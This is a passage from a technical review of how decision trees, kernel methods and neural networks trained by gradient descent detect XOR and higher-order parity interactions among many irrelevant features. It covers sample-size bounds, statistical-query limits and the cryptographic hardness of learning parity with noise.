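- Interaction Forests draw random pairs of features and divide a node using both. One of the possible divisions puts two opposite quarters of the plane in one group and the remaining quarters in the other, which is exactly the XOR pattern.

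With 500 samples, the mean squared error was 0.52 for ordinary forests, 0.20 for Random Split Random Forests and 0.15 for Interaction Forests, compared with about 1.03 for always predicting the average. Ordinary forests with a million samples did worse than either alternative with 5,000. Considering fewer features at each split did not help in this example.

These methods have a harder task when many features are irrelevant. At d = 1,000, a random first split uses a signal feature with probability 1/500, so a node needs about 1,150 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of including one. Each attempt also requires a search through all the remaining features for a partner. A method that draws random pairs needs about 1.15 million draws for a 90 per cent chance of drawing the signal pair. Both computations grow with d², as does testing every pair.

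### Looking ahead

A look-ahead tree algorithm chooses a split based on what later splits could achieve. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which simulates possible future splits down to a chosen depth before choosing the first one. With a depth of two, the algorithm evaluates a split on x₁ followed by a split on x₂ and finds a large combined gain, even though splitting on x₁ alone gains nothing.

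This restores the logarithmic sample size. A two-level search chooses one feature for the first split and one for each of the two branches, so it compares about d³ combinations. In the running example, the correct combination stands out once n exceeds about 6 log d/ρ², compared with 4 log d/ρ² for a search over pairs. The tree needs more samples because its two branches can choose different features. The computation is about d² for each node, because the algorithm can find the best feature for each branch separately.

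*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses XOR to compare a greedy tree with its own search, which looks several levels ahead. Under its assumptions, a greedy tree that minimises misclassification selects an irrelevant feature at the root, while the look-ahead search finds a tree with no training errors. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that, for some data distributions, a greedy tree is barely more than 50 per cent accurate, while trees that look ahead in their upper levels are nearly perfect.

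Much of the research on look-ahead tries to reduce the computation. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* (2026) trains a model to predict the value of later splits, using ordinary CART trees grown on resampled data. These trees are also greedy, so they have the same difficulty with a pure interaction. With 1,000 balanced features, few of these trees would split on x₁ and then x₂, so the model would have few examples to learn the value of splitting on x₁ first.

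Murthy and Salzberg found in 1995 that looking one level ahead sometimes made decision trees larger or less accurate. One likely reason is that look-ahead compares many more combinations at each node, and when a node has few samples, some irrelevant combination will often fit the labels well by chance.

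## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

A two-layer neural network computes several weighted sums of the features, passes each through a fixed non-linear function, and adds up the results with a second set of weights. Each weighted sum, together with its non-linear function, is a hidden unit. A kernel method also adds up functions of the features, but it chooses those functions without using the labels, which is why it needs order d² samples for XOR. Training a network changes the hidden units and can concentrate their weights on the two signal features. The number of samples this takes depends mostly on the first steps of training, when the signal is weakest.

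### A network with four hidden units

A common choice for the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Four hidden units of this kind reproduce the noise-free rule exactly:

f(x) = ½ [ σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₂ − x₁) ]

If x₁ and x₂ agree, their sum is 2 or −2. One of the first two terms is then 2 and the other three are zero, so f = 1. If they disagree, f = −1. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the same network with the signs reversed.

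All the irrelevant features have weight zero in this network, but training starts from random weights. With 1,000 features, each hidden unit's initial weight vector has only about 0.2 per cent of its squared length on the signal features.

### The first steps of training

Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the average loss on a batch of samples. Consider one hidden unit with input weights w₁ to w_d and output weight a. At the start the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero for every sample, and the hidden units barely affect one another. One step then changes weight j by

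η · a · (batch average of y · σ′(w·x) · xⱼ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and σ′ is the slope of the non-linear function.

The algebra is simplest for σ(z) = z²/2, whose slope is z. The batch average is then entry j of M multiplied by w. With unlimited data, the only non-zero entries of M are M₁₂ and M₂₁, both equal to ρ, so

change in w₁ = ηaρ · w₂

change in w₂ = ηaρ · w₁

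and the other weights stay where they are. If a is positive, each step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 + ηaρ and w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηaρ, so the unit turns towards x₁ + x₂. If a is negative, it turns towards x₁ − x₂. These are the directions that the four-unit network uses.

For a ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Glasgow handles this by pairing each sample with an equally likely one in which features 1 and 2 both have the opposite sign. The two samples have the same label, so their effects on w₁ and w₂ cancel unless the unit is on for one and off for the other. This happens only when features 1 and 2 decide whether the unit is on, and the chance of that is proportional to the size of the unit's signal weights relative to all its weights. The push on w₁ is therefore again proportional to w₂. If a has the same size as the whole vector of input weights, as in Glasgow's starting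 point, each step multiplies the signal part of the weights by

1 + ηρ/√(2π) ≈ 1 + 0.4ηρ

(Glasgow's labels have no noise. Flipping some of them at random multiplies the push by ρ.)

The signal part begins at about 1/√d of the unit's total length, or 0.03 at d = 1,000, so it has to grow about 32-fold to match the rest. With a learning rate of 0.1, this growth takes about 87 steps at ρ = 1 and 173 at ρ = 0.5. The number of steps grows only with log d.

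The network learns a main effect much faster than a pure interaction, because the gradient from a main effect does not depend on any other weight. If feature 2 is +1 in 60 per cent of samples, feature 1 has a correlation of 0.2ρ with the label, and the gradient on w₁ is about 0.1ρ|a|. At d = 1,000, the gradient from the pure interaction is about 0.013ρ|a|. Once w₁ has grown, it makes w₂ grow too, so a slight imbalance in a signal feature helps the network find the pair.

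### Why a batch needs about d samples

With a finite batch, the average for each weight also contains sampling noise. Since the unit is on for about half the samples, the noise in a batch of m samples is about 0.7|a|/√m. The push on a signal weight starts at about 0.4ρ|a|/√d. The two are equal at

m = πd/ρ²

At d = 1,000 this is about 3,100 samples without label noise and 12,600 at ρ = 0.5. In much smaller batches, the change in w₁ at any one step is mostly noise.

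The calculation also shows why training needs many steps. The noise affects all d weights, so its length in one step is about 0.7|a|√(d/m). For the signal to exceed this length after a single large step, m would need to be about πd²/ρ². Glasgow notes that earlier analyses using a single gradient step on the hidden units need at least order d² samples. Over many steps, the signal grows multiplicatively, while the noise from separate batches partly cancels.

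### Glasgow's theorem

Glasgow turned this argument into a theorem about ordinary training. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its input and output weights are trained at the same time, with a fresh batch at every step. The expected loss on new cases falls towards zero when d is large and each batch has at least d·polylog(d) samples, where polylog(d) is a fixed power of log d. The total number of samples is also d·polylog(d).

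The features in this theorem are binary and the label is −x₁x₂, so the only change is that hidden units with positive output weights turn towards x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the signal-finding phase, the network's output is small and the hidden units evolve almost independently, as in the calculation above. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, at least a tenth of the hidden units point strongly along each of the four directions in the four-unit network. The remaining units may never align with the signal.

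In the signal-heavy phase, the units that have learned the signal outgrow the others. A large input weight makes the output weight grow, which makes the input weight grow faster. If the output weights were fixed, both groups of units could grow at similar rates, and Glasgow's proof would not rule out a lasting contribution from the irrelevant features. The loss also keeps the four corners of the XOR square in balance, because the samples that the network classifies least confidently have the largest effect on the weights.

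Earlier results needed either more computation or a less standard method. Glasgow reports that Wei and colleagues had shown that about d samples are enough for a network to learn XOR, but only if one can find the best possible weights or train an infinitely wide network. Others reached a similar sample size by changing the architecture and the training algorithm.

The theorem describes how the sample size grows with d but doesn't specify the power of the logarithm, which matters at realistic sizes. At d = 1,000, ρ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, training for 173 steps with a fresh batch of 12,600 samples each would take about 2.2 million samples, slightly more than the quadratic kernel needs. Smaller steps allow smaller batches because the noise averages out over more steps. Glasgow leaves open whether the result holds for batches of one sample.

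### Gaussian features with no gap between the classes

With binary features, every sample is at a corner of the XOR square, well away from the boundary between the classes. Most real measurements are continuous, and some samples fall very close to the boundary. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends Glasgow's analysis to this case, with independent standard normal features and the sign of −x₁x₂ as the label.

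Early growth follows the same formula, with ρ replaced by the class correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. The growth rate in Braun and Imaizumi's analysis is 0.25η per step, which is 0.64 times the binary rate of 0.4η. Later, some hidden units grow faster than others, so Braun and Imaizumi track the average strength of four groups of units, one for each direction, and prove that the groups stay nearly balanced.

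The network again needs d·polylog(d) samples in total. The expected logistic loss is at most of order

1/√(log log d)

This bound falls extremely slowly, from 0.72 at d = 1,000 to 0.62 at d = 1,000,000, ignoring its unknown constant. Once the network classifies most samples confidently, only those near the boundary still change the weights much, so the groups of hidden units grow more and more slowly.

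The loss bound understates the classifier's accuracy. Braun and Imaizumi also prove that for any fixed distance ε, the network classifies a new case correctly with probability approaching 1 if both |x₁| and |x₂| exceed ε. At ε = 0.1, that covers 85 per cent of cases. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the share of misclassified cases tends to zero as d grows.

Neither theorem allows for label noise. In Braun and Imaizumi's experiments, flipping 5 per cent of the labels, which corresponds to ρ = 0.9, clearly worsened test performance, although the learned boundary moved only slightly. Replacing the Gaussian features with uniform ones did no harm. When features had unequal variances or were correlated, the network still learned the boundary, but the weights evolved less regularly.

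### Fitting the labels through irrelevant features

Both theorems use new samples at every step. In practice, an analyst has a fixed set of n samples and reuses them many times, so the network can fit the training labels without finding the signal.

The first gradient step already does much of this. From small random weights, it moves every hidden unit's weights along the vector v whose entries are the averages of y·xⱼ, the same one-feature scores that contain no information about the pair. For a new case x, v·x is therefore unrelated to the label. But each training sample contributed to v, so its value of v·x is shifted towards its label by d/n, with noise of about √(d/n). The linear rule that predicts the sign of v·x therefore classifies a fraction Φ(√(d/n)) of the training samples correctly, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

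| Samples n, with d = 1,000 | Training samples correct | New cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 50% |

The figures are the same at every ρ. At 170 samples, a search over pairs would usually find the signal at ρ = 0.5, while one such step gives nearly perfect training accuracy from features unrelated to the class. Further steps can remove the remaining errors, since with fewer samples than features some weighted sum almost always fits all the labels. As the training loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, including those that would have made w₁ and w₂ grow.

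In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Vardi, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved that this happens in a related problem. Their samples come from four clusters in an XOR pattern, and a constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. After one step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but it behaves as a linear classifier and is close to chance on new cases. Later in training, it classifies new cases almost as well as possible while still fitting the wrong training labels.

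Researchers call such a late improvement grokking. Expecting it in the running example with few samples would be risky because, as Braun and Imaizumi point out, the proof requires the clusters to move further apart as the number of features grows. In the running example, the corners of the XOR square stay the same distance apart as irrelevant features are added.

### How many samples per feature

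*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies when late improvement is possible with a fixed training set. In its main example, the features are Gaussian and the outcome depends on a single hidden direction. The outcome is z², where z is a weighted sum of the features. As in XOR, the average of every feature is the same whatever the outcome, so a method that uses only averages finds nothing.

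The network had a single hidden unit with a GeLU activation, a smooth version of the ReLU. Each training step used all the samples. With 5,000 features, the result depended strongly on the number of samples per feature.

| Samples per feature | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | The unit never found the hidden direction |
| 10 | It found the direction after about 300 steps, well after it began to overfit |
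| 15 | It found the direction after about 100 steps |
| 50 | It found the direction quickly, with little overfitting |

Montanari and Wang calculated a threshold of about 6 samples per feature for this unit, and 3.6 for a unit with a different non-linear function. The best spectral method needs only 0.5 samples per feature. The threshold for the network also depends on the loss, the learning rate and the starting weights.

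The explanation involves the same kind of eigenvalue transition as in principal component analysis. Early in training, the network learns any directions detectable from averages and partly overfits. The slope of the training loss then becomes small, and further progress depends on the loss's curvature. Above the threshold, the matrix of second derivatives has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hidden direction, so moving the weights along this eigenvector lowers the training loss. Just above the threshold, learning is slow because this eigenvalue is barely separate from the rest.

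Montanari and Wang show that if the non-linear function is quadratic near zero and the starting weights are tiny, gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix. This matrix is the average of the samples' tables of products, each weighted by the slope of the loss at zero. For logistic loss and labels of ±1, it is proportional to M, so such a network should begin to find the pair at M's threshold, about 4,570 samples for Gaussian features at d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5.

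The thresholds of 6 and 3.6 do not carry over to XOR, because the theorem assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the features, and an XOR label jumps at the axes. The theorem also describes the curvature only after a fixed number of steps. A heuristic argument, which the simulations support, predicts that the same threshold governs longer training.

Reusing samples can reduce the number required. For another problem with one hidden direction, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) compares training on the whole data set at every step with a single pass that uses each sample once. The single pass needs order d log d samples. Training on the whole set needs only order d if the non-linear function is a truncated quadratic, but has no advantage over a single pass if it is an ordinary, unbounded quadratic.

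*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies rules that depend on a few weighted sums of Gaussian features. It proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of these rules from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, if the hidden layer trains before the output layer. The computation grows roughly as d². To reach this efficiency, the hidden layer must train for more steps at larger d, as one would expect if the signal has to grow from 1/√d.

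### Penalties and optimisers that favour the original axes

Ordinary gradient descent from random weights is rotation-invariant, so it needs at least roughly d samples. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, does not change this, because rotating the weights leaves that sum the same.

An L1 penalty, which is applied to the sum of the absolute weights, does depend on the axes. A hidden unit with a single input weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Rotating its weight vector halfway towards a second feature gives two weights of 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours units that use few of the original features. The four-unit XOR network has eight non-zero input weights, while the memorising rule above spreads its weight over all 1,000 features. If training could find the network with the lowest penalised loss, far fewer than d samples might be enough.

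But gradient descent still has to find that network. At the start, w₁ and w₂ are no larger than the other weights, and an L1 penalty shrinks them all at the same rate. With too few samples, the penalty is as likely to remove a signal weight as an irrelevant one.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also breaks rotation invariance. It divides the average gradient for each weight by a measure of that weight's recent gradient size, so its steps depend on the chosen axes. At the first step, all weights, including those on the signal features, move by about the same amount, and only the direction depends on the data. With 170 samples, 1,000 features and ρ = 0.5, the direction for w₁ is right only about 55 per cent of the time. Adam may still help at later steps.

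The lower limit on sample size for rotation-invariant methods doesn't apply to networks trained with L1 penalties or Adam, so these networks could in principle need fewer samples. But being exempt from the limit doesn't guarantee that a method will need fewer. Glasgow describes an algorithm by Abbe and colleagues that uses the original coordinates and still needs about d samples for XOR.

A different starting point could help more, as it does for Liu and Ruan's kernel objective. If a hidden unit starts with a weight on feature 2 alone, it is active only when x₂ = +1, and feature 1 has a main effect among those samples. At ρ = 0.5, about 170 samples would be enough for feature 1 to get the largest gradient nine times in ten. A network with one such unit for each feature would need only order log d samples, but would again take order d² computation.

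Experiments with sparse connections suggest something similar. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested several additions to a standard network on two problems, including the noisy XOR clusters. Regulating the activity of the hidden units helped generalisation most, followed by making the connections sparser. The study aimed to make the switch from memorising to generalising faster and more reliable, so its results do not show how many samples sparse connections would save.

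### When a shortcut hides the interaction

Even with plenty of samples, a network can miss an interaction if another feature has a strong main effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar added such a feature to Glasgow's problem. The XOR rule −x₁x₂ still determines every label, but feature 3 now agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the samples, so a smaller λ means a stronger shortcut. At λ = 0.1, feature 3 alone predicts 90 per cent of the labels.

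Their simulation at λ = 0.1 used 100 features, ten hidden units and fresh batches of 5,000 samples. The weights on the shortcut grew exponentially and soon dominated every other part of the network, while the XOR signal stayed small.

The first gradient step explains why the network learns the shortcut before the interaction. The gradient on the shortcut weight has magnitude (½ − λ)|a|, or 0.4|a| at λ = 0.1. The gradient from the interaction starts at about 0.4|a|/√d, where d is the number of features, which is 0.04|a| with 100 features. With 10,000 features, the shortcut's gradient would be about 100 times as large as the interaction's.

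The shortcut then slows the learning of the XOR signal in two ways. The network soon classifies 90 per cent of the samples confidently, so those samples have little further effect on the weights. The shortcut also usually determines whether each hidden unit is on, so features 1 and 2 rarely do, and they can increase each other's weights only when they do.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when λ is far below 1/log d, the shortcut still dominates after roughly the training time that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. Accuracy then approaches 100 per cent on cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it disagrees. The theorem applies to very large d, and the simulation meets its conditions only loosely, since 1/log d is about 0.22 at d = 100.

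The network can recover when the shortcut is weaker. In simulations with larger λ, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned the XOR signal at around step 500. The network eventually classified both kinds of case correctly, with some hidden units carrying the XOR rule and others keeping the shortcut.

The recovery depends on the samples that contradict the shortcut. In an idealised calculation for one hidden unit, the XOR signal grows at a rate of

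2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut weight has settled. This is about 0.40 at λ = 0.1 and 0.014 at λ = 0.001, so the stronger shortcut delays the XOR signal by a factor of about 30. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the analysis of a full network open.

A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because a network that relied entirely on the shortcut at λ = 0.1 would still score 90 per cent. The shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.8, so the analyst can look for it with a t-test and then train a second network without that feature. The second network has only the interaction to learn, so if it beats chance on new cases, the data contain a further signal that the first network's accuracy did not reveal.

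## Interactions among three or more features

The running example extends to interactions of any order k. The label equals the product x₁x₂⋯xₖ with probability (1+ρ)/2 and its negative otherwise, and the other d − k features are irrelevant as before. With k = 3, a sample is more likely to be in class +1 when an even number of its three signal features are −1, and in class −1 when the number is odd.

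### Why smaller sets of features show nothing

Suppose an analyst examines all 1,000 features except x₃. Whatever values the other 999 take, x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and changing its sign reverses the sign of the product. The label is therefore +1 half the time for every combination of the 999 features. Together they carry 0 bits of information about the class, and adding x₃ raises this to 1 bit at ρ = 1. The same is true of any set that lacks a signal feature, so every test of fewer than k features fails at any sample size.

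For k = 3, all the pairwise methods fail. Every off-diagonal entry of M tends to zero, so the eigenvectors of M contain no signal. Both classes have mean zero and identity covariance, so per-class PCA and quadratic discriminant analysis cannot distinguish them either.

Testing a set that contains most of the signal features, but not all of them, does not help. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the products of two different sets of features are uncorrelated. If the signal features are 1, 2 and 3 and the test uses 1, 2 and 4, the two products agree only when x₃ = x₄, which is half the time. Among 1,000 features, 2,991 triples contain exactly two of the three signal features, and their scores look like those of any other wrong triple.

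### Few samples, many candidate sets

As with pairs, an analyst can test every set of k features by averaging the product of the label and the k features. The table is for d = 1,000 and uses the same criteria as the search over pairs, which are a 1 per cent chance of a false match at ρ = 1, and a Bonferroni correction with a 90 per cent chance of success at ρ = 0.5.

| Order k | Candidate sets | Base-2 logarithm | n at ρ = 1 | n at ρ = 0.5 | Multiplications at ρ = 0.5 |
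|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 18.9 | 26 | 170 | 8.5 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 166 million | 27.3 | 34 | 220 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 41 billion | 35.3 | 42 | 270 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 42.9 | 50 | 320 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Each extra signal feature raises the number of samples needed by 8 at ρ = 1 and by about 50 at ρ = 0.5, but multiplies the number of sets to search by 200 or more. At ten billion multiplications a second, the search over triples takes about four seconds and the search over sets of five takes three days. With 10,000 features and k = 5, the analyst needs about 420 samples instead of 320, but the search would take about 1,100 years.

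Without label noise, an analyst can find a five-way interaction without testing every set of five features. If y = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, then y·x₁x₂x₃ equals x₄x₅ in every sample. The analyst can therefore store the product of every pair of features across the samples, multiply y by the product of every triple, and look for a match. With 50 samples and 1,000 features, this takes 166 million lookups instead of 8.3 trillion tests. With label noise, the products no longer match exactly, but the faster searches for similar columns described for pairs can recover part of the saving.

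### Gaussian elimination

A different noise-free method is fast for every k. Recode each feature as b = 0 for +1 and b = 1 for −1, and recode the label in the same way. The label is then 1 exactly when an odd number of signal features are 1. Let sⱼ be 1 if feature j belongs to the signal set and 0 otherwise. Each sample gives one equation,

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + s_d b_d = label (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. With 1,000 features there are 1,000 unknowns, and 1,010 samples determine them all with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, then finds the signal set in roughly d³, or a billion, steps. This is more data than an exhaustive search needs, but the computation does not grow with k.

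Gaussian elimination removes unknowns by adding equations together, and label noise accumulates in the sums. If each label is right with probability (1+ρ)/2, the sum of m equations is right with probability

(1 + ρᵐ)/2

At ρ = 0.5, this is 50.05 per cent after adding just ten equations, and solving for 1,000 unknowns usually combines hundreds.

One could instead draw batches of 1,000 samples until one has no wrong labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, 37 per cent of batches are clean, so a few attempts are enough. At ρ = 0.5, a quarter of the labels are wrong and the chance of a clean batch is about 10⁻¹²⁵.

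### Is the noisy problem still hard?

Cryptographers call the noisy problem learning parity with noise, and many encryption schemes depend on its difficulty. In the usual version, the hidden set can contain any number of features. At a constant noise level, the best known algorithm takes 2^O(d/log d) steps, which *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) describes as only slightly better than exhaustive search. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers conjecture that the problem stays hard even when the share of wrong labels is only on the order of log²d/d. At that rate, the chance that d samples all have correct labels shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d.

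If the set is known to have only k features, there are about d^k sets to try instead of 2^d. Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that any algorithm still needs d^Ω(k) steps, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm does better, even with unlimited samples.

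Nobody has proved this conjecture. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026; revised in September) still calls the hardness of the usual version a foundational assumption in cryptography. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relies on it to prove that another learning problem is hard.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical constraints, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the result speeds up every problem with a suitable reduction to 3-SAT. Its examples include vertex cover and k-set cover, but not noisy parity. For fixed k, the parity conjecture concerns the exponent of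 a polynomial running time, and a faster algorithm for problems that take exponential time need not lower that exponent.

The refutation also has no practical effect on searches of this size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm that attains the main bound is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The noisy-parity conjecture appears to have no published refutation as of early December 2026, although the refutation of ETH, another long-trusted assumption, is a reason for some caution.

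Learning with errors (LWE) is a similar problem whose equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) studied noise-free rules that depend on k features, where k grows slowly with d and the features can have any joint distribution. Under a strong assumption about LWE, no algorithm can learn all such rules in much less time than a search over all sets of k features. The exponent of d in Vardi's lower bound is smaller than k by a factor of about log k · log log d. The bound does not apply to the running example, where the features are independent and Gaussian elimination solves the noise-free case.

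CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on some structured versions of LWE, but no improved attack on the unstructured version, which Vardi assumes is hard.

### The statistical-query model

Noisy parities have been proved hard for a large class of algorithms, though not for every algorithm. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns described in 1998, an algorithm can request only averages of functions of the features and the label, not individual samples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Estimating one average this accurately takes about 1/τ² samples. T-tests, entries of M and steps of gradient descent all use averages of this kind.

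Parities are hard in this model because they are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose the function in a query takes values between −1 and 1. The squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can have a correlation above τ with it. For all other parities, the answer could be the same as if the labels were coin flips. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidate sets.

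With τ = 0.1, which takes about 100 samples, a query can rule out at most 100 sets. At d = 1,000 and k = 5, an algorithm therefore needs at least 83 billion queries to rule out all the wrong sets. An exhaustive search rules out one set per query. The limit does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it adds individual samples together exactly, which the model does not allow.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turned this into a limit for gradient descent on a network with r parameters, trained for T steps. For a chance P of learning every parity of order k, it needs roughly

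r · T · n ≥ (P/2) · (number of candidate sets)

ignoring logarithms. If the product is smaller, then for some parity the errors in the gradients can make training proceed exactly as it would without any signal.

For k = 5 and d = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 4 × 10¹² at P = 1. A network with a million parameters, trained on 10,000 samples, would meet the condition after about 410 steps. Training can still fail when the condition is met, and known training methods need far more samples at this size. The limit also assumes that gradient errors can be the worst possible within the tolerance, while real sampling errors are random.

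### How a network finds a higher-order parity

In the previous section, the gradient on w₁ in a hidden unit was proportional to w₂. For a general parity, the gradient on weight j is the average of y·xⱼ times the slope of the unit's non-linear function. If feature j is a signal feature, y·xⱼ equals the product of the other k − 1 signal features, apart from label noise. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly the slope correlates with that product. When all d weights have similar sizes and the unit has a suitable threshold, this correlation is of order

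d^(−(k−1)/2)

For an irrelevant feature, y·xⱼ is a product of k + 1 features, and its correlation with the slope is smaller than for a signal feature by a factor of order d. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. Because of it, gradient descent can favour the signal features from the first step, even though the network is not built to favour rules with few features.

Such a small gradient is hard to measure. Sampling noise has size 1/√n, so the gradient is detectable only when n is of order d^(k−1)/ρ². At d = 1,000 and ρ = 1, this is about a million samples for k = 3 and 10¹² for k = 5, ignoring constant factors. An exhaustive search needs 34 samples for k = 3 and 50 for k = 5.

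Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on noise-free parities of two, three or four features among 10, 20 or 30. They counted a trial as solved if the network got all 8,192 test cases right within 100,000 training steps. For every combination of architecture, initialization, loss and batch size in their main experiments, networks solved the problem in at least 5 of 25 trials with at least one learning rate.

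In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Three observations suggest that this was not random search, in which the network drifts until it happens to find the right set of features. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million trials with one set-up did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which random samples the network received. Finally, a random search through starting weights would take time exponential in d, while the observed times grew roughly as a power of d that depended on k.

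Barak and colleagues argue that during the plateau, the weights on the relevant features grow gradually without yet improving accuracy. They proved this for a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each using a separate block of features. When trained with very small steps, this network has an error of at least 49 per cent for nearly all of the time before it converges. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never find an interaction. An analyst could instead check whether a few input weights are growing steadily, though with too few samples those weights may belong to irrelevant features.

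These experiments used at most 30 features, and the power law did not hold at larger sizes, where the exponent worsened. According to a comparison in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary two-layer networks requires on the order of d^(k+1) samples.

### Fewer samples with sign gradient descent

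Kou and colleagues reduced the sample size to order d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, with sign gradient descent. This method uses the gradient only to choose the direction in which each weight moves, and it moves all weights by the same amount except those whose gradient is below a threshold. Those weights change only through weight decay, which steadily shrinks them.

Their network uses the non-linear function zᵏ. For k = 3, eight hidden units represent the rule exactly:

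Σ s₁s₂s₃ (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃)³ = 48 x₁x₂x₃

where the sum runs over all eight choices of signs s₁, s₂ and s₃. With this function, the slope of a hidden unit is a polynomial of degree k − 1. It cannot correlate with a product of k + 1 features, so the expected gradient on an irrelevant weight is exactly zero. Each batch needs order d^(k−1) samples for the signal gradients to pass the threshold while the noise in the others stays below it. Training then takes about log d steps.

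Each sample gives one gradient for each of d features, so d^(k−1) samples provide on the order of dᵏ queries, which matches the statistical-query limit. For k = 2, the method needs on the order of d samples, as in Glasgow's theorem. Edelman and colleagues note that fixed kernels need on the order of dᵏ samples, and that widening a network or training it longer does not help if the network's hidden units stay close to their starting weights.

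### Trading width for data

A network can also learn from fewer samples if it has more hidden units. Edelman and colleagues started each unit with non-zero weights on only s randomly chosen features. They proved that when s is smaller than k, on the order of (d/k)^s units and (d/k)^(k−s−1) samples are enough to identify the signal features. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, this gives the following sizes, ignoring constants.

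| Non-zero starting weights per unit | Hidden units | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 million |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 200 |

A unit that starts with two of the five signal features has only three left to find. About one random pair in 50,000 consists of two signal features, so a network with tens of thousands of units is likely to have a unit that starts with such a pair. The extra units work as a parallel search, much like the separate starting points in Liu and Ruan's method. Experiments showed the same trade-off between width and sample size. Edelman and colleagues also tested wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, and the networks sometimes outperformed tuned random forests.

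Simply adding hidden units is not enough if they all compute nearly the same function. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure effective width, which is the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden units closely. For networks with non-negative starting weights, they found that the signal becomes detectable in the gradients only when

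effective width × samples ≈ d^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. With 1,000 features and k = 3, a network could meet this with an effective width of 1,000 and 1,000 samples, or with ten times the width and a tenth of the samples.

Once a network's effective width exceeds the number of samples, it can fit the training labels with its initial hidden units, before it has found the signal. Widening it further may then require a penalty on the output weights. At k = 3 and d = 1,000, this problem begins at about the width at which 1,000 samples become enough to detect the signal. Singh and colleagues derived these results for an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients, so ordinary training may not reach the limit.

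### Stepping stones and leap complexity

Many rules that depend on a three-way product also have lower-order effects that lead to it. Suppose the average label for given feature values is

(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃)/3

Feature 1 now has a correlation of 1/3 with the label. Once an analyst has found it, they can find feature 2 by testing the average of y·x₁xⱼ for each remaining feature. A third round, using y·x₁x₂xⱼ, finds feature 3. At d = 1,000, about 300 samples are enough for all three rounds to succeed 90% of the time, and the search takes about 3,000 tests instead of 166 million.

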